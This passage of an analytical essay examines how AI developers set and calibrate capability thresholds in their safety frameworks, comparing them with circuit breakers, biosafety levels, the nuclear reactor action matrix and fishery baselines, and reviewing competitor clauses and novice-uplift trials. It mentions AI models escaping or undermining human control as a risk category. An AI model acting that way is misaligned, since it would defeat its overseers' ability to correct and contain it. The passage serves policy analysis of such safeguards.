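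The 7 per cent line then stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, though the S&P 500 still closed between 5 and 12 per cent down on each of the four days. The group consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), written after the first two halts, concluded more cautiously that they might have slowed the slide.

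China's version lasted four trading days. After steep falls in 2015, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges adopted a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if they fell 7 per cent. The rule took effect on 4 January 2016. Prices reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune reports that critics of such rules argue that nervous investors sell early to avoid being trapped by a halt. China's thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to hurry. Past price data could have shown how often shares fell by 5 per cent, but not how investors would behave once such a fall could stop them from selling.

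### What a clean record can show

To calibrate their thresholds, AI developers have neither dozens of past crises nor an indicator like share prices, which can be used to test a trading rule every day. By their own judgement, their models have reached only a handful of capability thresholds, and no catastrophe has followed. Without a catastrophe, nobody can count hits or misses. Even false alarms are uncertain, because a year without harm after a developer adds safeguards could mean that the safeguards worked or that the danger was never there.

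Drehmann and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, with data from only four crises, when they tested the price of insurance against a bank's default as an indicator. This price tends to be low before a crisis because investors are complacent. A threshold of 0.2 percentage points caught all four crises, 0.1 caught two, and 0.05 caught none. The researchers warned that no result from so few crises could be statistically robust.

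A simple calculation shows how little a short clean record proves. Suppose a safety framework fails in a fraction q of the episodes in which a model reaches a threshold, and that episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

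q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 45 per cent is an upper limit, and someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after five clean episodes, estimate the chance of failure at about one in seven. But five episodes can't separate a good framework from a poor one, because a framework that fails 30 per cent of the time still has a one-in-six chance of a clean record. When the possible loss is 1,000 times the cost of precautions, the failure rate that matters is around 0.1 per cent, and it would take about 3,000 clean episodes to show that a framework's rate is that low.

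Waiting for more episodes doesn't solve the problem. If developers together reached ten thresholds a year, they would need three years to collect 30 episodes. At the present pace, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that period, so the first episodes would reveal little about the models involved in the last ones. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure, but a theft of model weights may go undetected.

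### Substitutes for repeated episodes

Near-misses are more common than disasters. Developers can count the times a model gets past a safeguard in a test, or a user obtains dangerous instructions but never acts on them. Borio and Lowe wanted to extend their data in this way by adding periods of financial strain, such as the early 1990s in Britain and the United States. But estimating how many near-misses occur for each disaster still requires data on disasters. A rise in reported near-misses may also reflect better reporting by staff.

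Drills are easier to interpret. American exchanges and their data services rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. In 2019, while preparing the first rehearsal of reopening after a full-day closure, they found that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways and that one data system would have rejected the official closing prices. They fixed both problems. In 2022 the SEC, the American securities regulator, described a rule change that requires an exchange to join every industry-wide test and help write a report after any real halt.

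An AI developer could similarly rehearse withdrawing a model or cutting off access to its weights. The zero-failure formula suits drills better than real episodes because the developer can repeat a drill under similar conditions. Thirty drills without a failure would suggest that the response fails less than about 10 per cent of the time, at least when staff expect a drill and nobody is resisting. They would not test whether the capability threshold is in the right place.

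Pooling incident data across AI companies would follow the method of the banking studies, which pooled crises across countries. Borio and Lowe studied 38 crises in 27 countries, too few per country for any one of them to calibrate a threshold alone. The Basel Committee could defend a common threshold because it found that the same thresholds worked about equally well in different countries. AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and then share records that could embarrass them. Their models also have similar designs and training data, so one weakness may affect several at once. If the outcomes of any two episodes had a correlation of 0.2, 30 pooled episodes would, by a standard approximation, provide about as much information as four independent ones.

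Experts can make forecasts without data on past disasters, but nobody can check those forecasts if no disasters have occurred. Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve quickly, such as benchmark scores. Even these forecasts can quickly prove wrong, as Cotra's forecast of time horizons did. A good record on such questions is a weak reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about rare catastrophes.

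Bank regulators increasingly choose to act early. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that require extra capital, or are about to, even when risk looks normal. The requirement is usually between 0.5 and 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Regulators do this partly because they may not recognise a growing danger in time. Britain released its buffer after the referendum on leaving the EU and again during the pandemic, and a credit indicator could not have predicted either event.

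An AI developer could likewise apply its next set of safeguards to models that are still clearly below the threshold. It would learn how often the safeguards block legitimate work, what they cost and how attackers try to get around them. Frequent early action has drawbacks. In 1997 a New York Stock Exchange rule diverted computerised orders for five minutes on 37 occasions. None of these revealed an imbalance large enough to justify stopping trade in a share, and regulators said the rule should probably be abolished. Early action also can't show whether an unprotected model would have caused harm. But unlike the other substitutes, it makes the exact threshold matter less, because the safeguards are already working if the developer has set the threshold too high.

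## Staged levels in AI frameworks compared with those in other fields

Regulators who are unsure where to set a single threshold can set several, with a mild response at the first and a severe one at the last. If one threshold is misplaced, the others still work. American bank supervisors do this with their five capital categories, and AI developers have published their own levels. The AI levels measure something different from most older ones, and developers have been vaguest about the highest levels.

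### Biosafety levels and the reactor action matrix

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms use four biosafety levels. American guidance sets the level by how easily an organism infects people, how badly it harms them, whether a vaccine or treatment exists and what the researchers plan to do with it. Level 1 covers organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 covers germs that can spread through the air and kill, such as tuberculosis, and adds controlled airflow. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The level falls if the work becomes safer, so the weakened yellow fever virus in the vaccine needs only level 2, although the wild virus normally needs level 3.

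Biosafety levels describe the hazard an organism poses, not how carefully people work with it, so carelessness doesn't move a laboratory from level 2 to level 3. Because the organism already exists and scientists know roughly what it does, a laboratory can build the rooms it needs before bringing the organism in.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, uses levels to judge how well operators run their plants. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, describes how the NRC evaluates each operating reactor every quarter. The NRC uses its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen indicators that the owners submit to place each reactor in one of five columns of a chart called the action matrix.

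The NRC grades each problem by its importance for safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high). A reactor with only green results stays in column 1 and gets ordinary inspections. According to NRC (2017), a single white result moves the reactor to column 2 and brings an extra inspection to find the cause. A yellow result moves it to column 3, and multiple or repeated failures move it to column 4, where the agency's headquarters gets involved. A reactor in column 5 is not allowed to operate.

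An operator can't leave a column just by improving its figures. Under the NRC's current manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), if an indicator returns to green before inspectors finish their extra inspection, the agency issues a substitute finding of the same severity, which keeps the reactor in its column. Only the NRC's executive director for operations can approve a departure from the matrix, and must inform the commissioners. The NRC has counted 23 departures since 2000. In February 2015, for example, it moved the Monticello plant in Minnesota to column 2 instead of column 4. The decision is public, so anyone who thinks it was too lenient can look it up.

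The milder steps can also uncover problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a science advocacy group, describes how the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona dismissed early signs of decline as isolated events and statistical flukes. The extra inspections in column 2 then found several more such events. As the plant fell into columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced its senior managers. One plant can't show how often this happens, but a rule whose only threshold was for closing the plant would not have triggered those inspections.

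### Anthropic's levels, before and after

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after biosafety levels, but its levels describe abilities that a model might acquire. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model that gives information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level.

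A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic then had to secure the weights so that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal them, and a state could steal them only at significant expense. It also promised not to deploy the model until thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe.

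Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to specify its capabilities and warning signs before training any ASL-3 model, a process it called "building the airplane while flying it". It acknowledged that this was a weakness of the comparison with biosafety, since the higher ASLs covered systems that nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens.

In March 2025, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete groups. The same revision added a threshold above ASL-3, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judge that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped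 specifying safety levels for future models, though it still uses "ASL-3" as the name for safeguards already in use.

Anthropic now says that if a future model could replace the scarce experts needed to create a new biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. It recommends this for the whole industry, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an outside review of its risk report.

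### High, Critical and the critical capability levels

OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical one enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the whole engineering process when connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An AI system reaches High for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineering assistant would. It reaches Critical if, for several months, it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time a generation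 took in 2024.

OpenAI requires strong security for models at the High level and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it requires only strong security. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An earlier version of the framework had "low" and "medium" levels, but the company removed them because they played no part in its work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework sets no required level of assurance, even for its written safeguards.

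Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical capability levels. Three concern misuse through weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, and two concern models that accelerate AI research or fully automate the work of a research team. The framework recommends a security standard for each level, with the highest for automated research. Google may release a model that has reached one of these levels only after an internal body accepts a safety case for it. But the company may wait until a model reaches a level before choosing the other safeguards.

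In April 2026 Google added two lower "tracked" levels. One covers help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the earlier step but says Google doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe". If Google's staff can't tell them apart either, the two weapons levels will function as a single level.

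| System | Levels | Indicator | Who assigns the level | Written response? | Way back down | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 4 | Danger of the organism and the work | The laboratory, following official guidance | Yes | A safer strain or procedure | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits |
| Reactor action matrix | 5 | Inspection findings and owners' data | The NRC | Yes | A satisfactory extra inspection | No operation |
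| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 defined, more planned | Tests of dangerous abilities | Anthropic | Up to ASL-3 | Better outside defences | Undefined |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 separate thresholds | Any relevant evidence | Anthropic | Company plans, plus advice to the industry | None stated | A strong argument for safety, as advice |
| OpenAI | 2 in each of 3 areas | Tests and overall judgement | OpenAI | High only | Safeguards may ease if a rival releases a similar model | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
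| Google DeepMind | 5 critical, 2 tracked | Early-warning tests and expert judgement | Google | Security for critical levels; other safeguards may follow later | Recommended security may ease | Very strong security, if the whole field adopts it |

### A level the developer wants to reach

A reactor falls to column 3 because something has gone wrong, and its owner wants to fix it. An AI model reaches a higher level because it has become more capable, which is usually what the developer was trying to achieve. The ability to find software flaws, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. The developer therefore wants the capability without the expense of being at a higher level, and the simplest way to avoid that expense is to dispute the evidence that the model has reached it. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was part of the case for the 2026 rewrite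 of Anthropic's policy. The old policy could require costly safeguards or even a pause when a model reached a higher threshold, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

The levels also mostly rise, because a model doesn't lose its abilities and the next one is usually stronger. But the danger from a given ability can shrink. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to move a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyberattacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available for reasons other than rivals' language models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow some safeguards to be eased when rivals' models are already available. None of the three companies requires an outside check before relaxing a level or safeguard, whereas the NRC inspects a reactor before letting it out of a column.

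A procedure for lowering a level matters even if developers seldom use it. If a false alarm imposes a permanent burden, the people who decide whether a model has reached a level will hesitate to say that it has. They can act on weaker evidence if they know they can reverse the decision once they have better tests.

### Should developers leave the top level open?

Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving the highest levels open. Nobody in 2023 could have known which safeguards a model of 2026 would need, and a detailed list might have led the company to spend money on the wrong ones. Anthropic revised even its ASL-3 list. In October 2024 it replaced many of the specific controls with the results they were meant to achieve. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large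 numbers of users getting around the safeguards. Williams and Freund add that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep.

But a company can't break a promise it hasn't spelled out. Engineers can't build towards a level that hasn't been defined, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it. The insider change shows what a written standard adds. Anthropic could still weaken the standard just as it came into force, but everyone could see what it had removed and judge the explanation. If the company had written the standard only that month, there would have been no earlier version to compare it with.

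Asking developers for an argument instead of a list still constrains them somewhat, but only if someone else decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Bank supervisors had similar freedom over lending standards and rarely used those standards.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes defining levels by how much risk a model would pose without safeguards, which requires no list of controls. A company might set ASL-4 at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, and ASL-3 at one in a million. This would give the top level a meaning before anyone knows how to meet it, but deciding a model's level would depend on risk estimates that nobody can yet produce reliably. If experts' estimates differed forty-fold, their range would often include one of the two thresholds, though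 never both, because the thresholds are a hundredfold apart.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is a better compromise than leaving the level blank or listing speculative safeguards. In 2025 the company didn't know what safeguards such a model would need, so it committed to stopping development until it did. A level without defined safeguards can therefore bind a developer, provided that the developer can't continue its own work until it defines them.

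The weakness is that OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had already done so. On 1 September, OpenAI said the safeguards had to stop malicious users and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, and in the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. They may well have been, but within a month OpenAI had both set the standard and decided that its own finished model met it.

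### Whether graduated responses carry over

The lower steps carry over well to AI frameworks. A developer can admit that a model may be approaching a dangerous level if the admission commits it only to some extra testing and an early start on safeguards. The extra tests may reveal what the first ones missed, as the inspections at Palo Verde did. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, before its automated-research threshold. It should do so, because the present text has no milder step below that threshold.

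Developers can't assume that models will pass through the steps one at a time. Most failing banks skipped at least one stage of the capital rule, and a new AI model can be above several thresholds when its training ends. The rules for each step therefore have to require preparation for the next. Anthropic originally promised this kind of preparation when it said it would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It later dropped the promise on the grounds that capabilities don't fall into neat groups. That is a good argument against numbering the levels, but it does little to justify dropping the preparation.

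The last step also needs to be severe, because a developer that can always respond with a little more testing or monitoring may never stop. The NRC can be patient with a plant in column 2 because it can close a plant in column 5. OpenAI's framework has a final step of this kind, but it requires almost nothing until a model reaches High, when the danger is already serious. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains many measures that grow stricter, but no capability level at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. The graduated responses of the older regimes are worth copying, but only together with a final stop that the developer can't lift on its own.

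## Fixed and moving reference points

If a final stop depends on how a model compares with other tools, the stop can cease to apply without the developer lifting it. When those tools improve, an unchanged model can fall back below the threshold.

The European deficit limit doesn't have this weakness. It stays at 3 per cent of national output however much other governments borrow, although the sum in euros grows with the economy. If the treaty had instead set the limit one percentage point above the average deficit of the countries that use the euro, the limit would have risen just as borrowing became excessive. In 2009 those countries together ran a deficit of a little over 6 per cent, which would have put the limit above 7 per cent. Such a limit would be relative, because it depends on a baseline that can move, while the 3 per cent limit is absolute.

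### What developers compare their models with

Most AI thresholds are relative. In biology, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared what attackers with funding, up to a year and no expertise could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Its current policy still mentions the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. For known weapons, it gives no baseline date, and a model only has to "significantly help".

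OpenAI's reference year falls before ChatGPT's release and Anthropic's falls after it, so the same model will usually show less uplift by Anthropic's measure.

For automated research, the baseline is a rate of progress. In February Anthropic set the threshold at two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018–2024, made in a single year. Its 2025 policy had put that average at about 35-fold a year, from 4.2 times as much computing power, algorithms 2.8 times as efficient and a threefold gain from improvements after training. Two years at that rate would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold. In April Anthropic stopped using a fixed period and set the threshold at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In July it added that progress must also be double the fastest earlier rate.

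Suppose that without AI's help progress would now have slowed to ninefold a year, and that the fastest earlier rate was 35-fold. Growth of 100-fold a year would cross the April line (9 × 9 = 81) but fall far short of the July line (35 × 35, or about 1,200). Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace is weak evidence of that even if AI sustains it. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but a developer in that position would depend on AI for much of its progress, and its safeguards would still have to keep up with 100-fold growth.

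Some companies also compare their models with their rivals'. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implied comparisons of this kind in six companies' frameworks. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, counting a model as critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

| Threshold | Compared with | Can the baseline move? |
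|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, Critical in self-improvement | Pace of progress in 2024 | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023, given as an example | Not while that date stands |
| Anthropic, automated research | Expected progress without AI's help, and the fastest earlier rate | Yes |
| Meta, critical (2025) | A world without this particular model | Yes |

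### How a fivefold uplift becomes 1.1-fold

Suppose 2 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with existing tools, and a new model raises this to 10 per cent, a fivefold uplift. If the company's threshold is a twofold uplift, the model crosses it and the company must add safeguards.

A year later, 9 per cent of novices complete the task with free public tools. The company retests the same model and finds that 10 per cent of novices still succeed with it. The uplift is now 10/9, or about 1.1-fold, so the model no longer meets the threshold.

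The two calculations answer different questions. Under the C/L rule, withholding a model is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm. With p₁ as the chance of harm if the company releases the model and p₀ as the chance if it doesn't, the condition is

(p₁ − p₀) × L > C

Withholding the model would have prevented eight successes per 100 attempts in the first year and one in the second. A relative line therefore measures what one company can achieve by withholding its model, and is a poor measure of how dangerous the world has become.

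A relative threshold can also miss a large increase made in small steps. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate to 1.9 times what they achieve with whatever is already public. Starting from 2 per cent, five releases take the rate to 3.8, 7.2, 14, 26 and 50 per cent. No release reaches the twofold threshold, although the rate has risen 25-fold. Against a baseline fixed at 2 per cent, the second release would have crossed the threshold.

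Ratios also don't show how many successes a model adds, and freezing the reference point doesn't fix this. A model that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent gives a fivefold uplift but adds only four successes per 10,000 attempts. A rise from 50 to 90 per cent is less than twofold but adds 4,000.

### Unfished biomass

Fishery managers have long had to choose a baseline for a stock that people have already depleted. Many use unfished biomass, an estimate of how much the stock would weigh if nobody had fished it. For most groundfish stocks on the Pacific coast of the United States, managers set the overfished threshold at 25 per cent of unfished biomass.

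In a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that without such an anchor, each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and does the same. Under the same 25 per cent rule, a scientist who began work when the stock in the example was at 400,000 tonnes would put the line at 100,000, and a successor who began when it had fallen to 100,000 would put it at 25,000.

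Pauly's evidence was mostly anecdotal, as his title indicates. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later became rare. The essay explains a mechanism well but doesn't measure how often it misled managers. Unfished biomass also has a weakness, because scientists seldom observed the stock before fishing began and have to estimate its original size with models.

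The sea also changes, so a stock might not return to its old size even if all fishing stopped. For the main tropical tunas of the western Pacific, managers therefore estimate what the stock would weigh today, under recent natural conditions, if nobody were fishing. This baseline can move with the water temperature or the food supply, but heavy fishing doesn't lower it. Anthropic's April definition similarly compares actual progress with the progress expected without AI's contribution. Comparing a model with rivals' current models instead lets the industry's own activity shift the baseline. AI developers face this problem sooner than fishery scientists did, because what counts as a normal model changes within months rather than over a career.

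### The competitor clauses

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, concedes that readers could easily take the policy for a binding promise.

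Williams and Freund explain that before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards that it might weaken if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

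The policy also has clauses that can raise Anthropic's standard of protection. If every rival with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection and to delay its own work until it can. It will also make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

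OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is.

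These conditions make any override under the clause visible. But a rival's weak safeguards could also influence an ordinary release decision under the same framework, without any announcement. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for such a release, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", and none of the clause's conditions applies to that step.

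### When a rival's model makes another one harmless

The case for relative thresholds is strong in simple situations. If a free public model already gives any attacker the same help, strict safeguards on a second model burden its honest users without protecting anyone. An absolute threshold would require those safeguards anyway. Developers also have strategic reasons to match rivals, but this argument would hold even without competition.

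Williams and colleagues point out that this assumes attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. In the example, suppose only half of novices know about the public tools that give a 9 per cent success rate, and the other half still succeed 2 per cent of the time. The average success rate is then 5.5 per cent. If everyone knows about the company's model, releasing it without safeguards raises that average by 4.5 points instead of one.

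The argument hardly applies to other dangers. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other chatbots tell their users. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same, independent chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to almost 2 per cent. OpenAI's clause covers all three of the company's risk areas, including self-improvement, but it would be easier to defend if it covered only misuse.

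A company must also judge a rival's model from outside, and even its own model can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold. Rivals also keep many of their safeguards secret. If a company overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates its safeguards, it has a stronger case for relaxing its own safeguards. Companies already face pressure to interpret evidence in the way that suits them, and here they have less evidence to correct them.

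Marginal-risk reasoning fails when every company uses it, even with perfect information. Suppose five companies each offer a model that lets 10 per cent of novices succeed, and only 2 per cent would succeed without any of the five. If one company withdraws its model, novices can use another, and 10 per cent still succeed. Each company can correctly report that its marginal risk is zero, yet together they have raised the success rate by eight percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

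Older industries also use relative rules, but usually to tighten standards rather than loosen them. A European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. An airline could not get a regulator to relax its maintenance rules because a competitor had crashed more often. Anthropic's promises to match better safeguards resemble the transport principle, but the clauses that permit weaker safeguards let the least careful developer set the baseline.

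### Frozen baselines and absolute ceilings

Freezing the baseline solves the five-company problem because the comparison then covers what all five have added together since a given date. OpenAI already does this with its baselines of 2021 tools and the 2024 pace of progress. But as a frozen baseline ages, it may become too easy to beat. Every capable model may eventually outperform the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, and the threshold will then no longer distinguish between them. The danger may also have fallen for good reasons, such as a new vaccine. A developer should be able to update the baseline for such reasons, but not because other AI models have become more helpful. Anthropic drew almost exactly this distinction in its 2023 policy, which excluded rivals' language models from the grounds for lowering a safety level.

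A frozen baseline works only as well as the developer can reproduce it. A developer could store an open-weight model and a collection of reference material from the baseline year, and give them to the control group in every later trial. But it couldn't recruit novices with the same experience. A novice recruited in 2028 will have used AI for years and may have learned things from newer models that a novice in 2021 didn't know. The control group would then do better than it should, and the uplift would look too small. Developers could at least publish the uplift over both old and current tools. An uplift of fivefold over 2021 tools but only 1.1-fold over today's would show that the model had stayed dangerous while the alternatives caught up.

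Another remedy is to add an absolute ceiling. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's Critical line, a sustained fivefold speed-up, would allow about three years' worth of progress before it was crossed. It proposes a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, whatever the pace. The critique's estimate was that this would leave roughly two years to prepare. At the present pace, models would go from today's 27 hours to two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, in about 13 months. A line like this can't drift, but METR would need much longer tasks than it has now to measure it. The two-month figure is also somewhat arbitrary, by the critique's own account.

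In biology, a ceiling could apply to the success rate itself. With a ceiling of 8 per cent, the model in the example would breach it in both years, even though withholding the model in the second year would prevent only one success per 100 attempts. The response therefore has to include measures that work against every source of help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and most of those are beyond a single developer's power. Anthropic's policy contains a mild form of this idea, in which the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small, but doesn't have to stop.

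A developer can still use current tools and rivals' models to argue for a lighter response, but only after using a frozen baseline or an absolute ceiling to determine whether its own model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's competitor clause follows that order, so its model would remain High and outsiders could see that the company had softened its response. Under a threshold like Meta's, the same facts could mean that the model never crossed the threshold, so the company would have no override to announce.

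## Experiments that try to measure dangerous capability

Someone has to measure how much the model adds to whichever baseline a developer chooses. Laboratory trials that compare novices with and without a model measure this most directly. Before 2026, few such trials had been published, and those were either brief or had no more than ten participants.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial is not known to cause disease. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials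 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Researchers gave 77 randomly chosen people access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 participants could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube but no language model. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by two and a half. If a safety framework set its threshold at a twofold uplift, this trial could not show whether the models had crossed it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need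 at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from such a low starting rate. However, a fivefold uplift looks unlikely for these models and users.

Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. When the task was to grow cells, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so although it is a good reason to run another trial, it is weak evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

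The effect was small even though the models of 2025 already outperformed experts on written biology tests. Those tests left out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

An attacker may have more time, money and skill than these participants, and will have newer models. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. At the present doubling time, software time horizons more than quadruple in that time, although models' ability to help with biology may grow more slowly. On 24 February, Anthropic gave this delay as a main reason why the laboratory evidence on its own models remained ambiguous.

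Tests on a computer are easier to organise. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people without a scientific background to answer written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience to do longer coding tasks. But the group of 10 still worked for two months, and computer tests don't cover the manual skills that laboratory work requires.

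### The zone of ambiguity

Developers don't run a laboratory trial for every model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a sequence that starts with cheaper methods. A developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one that it already considers safe. If it doesn't, experts identify the missing skills that usually stop an attacker, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies them. If the developer can no longer name a skill that the model fails to supply, it runs a trial that simulates much of the attack.

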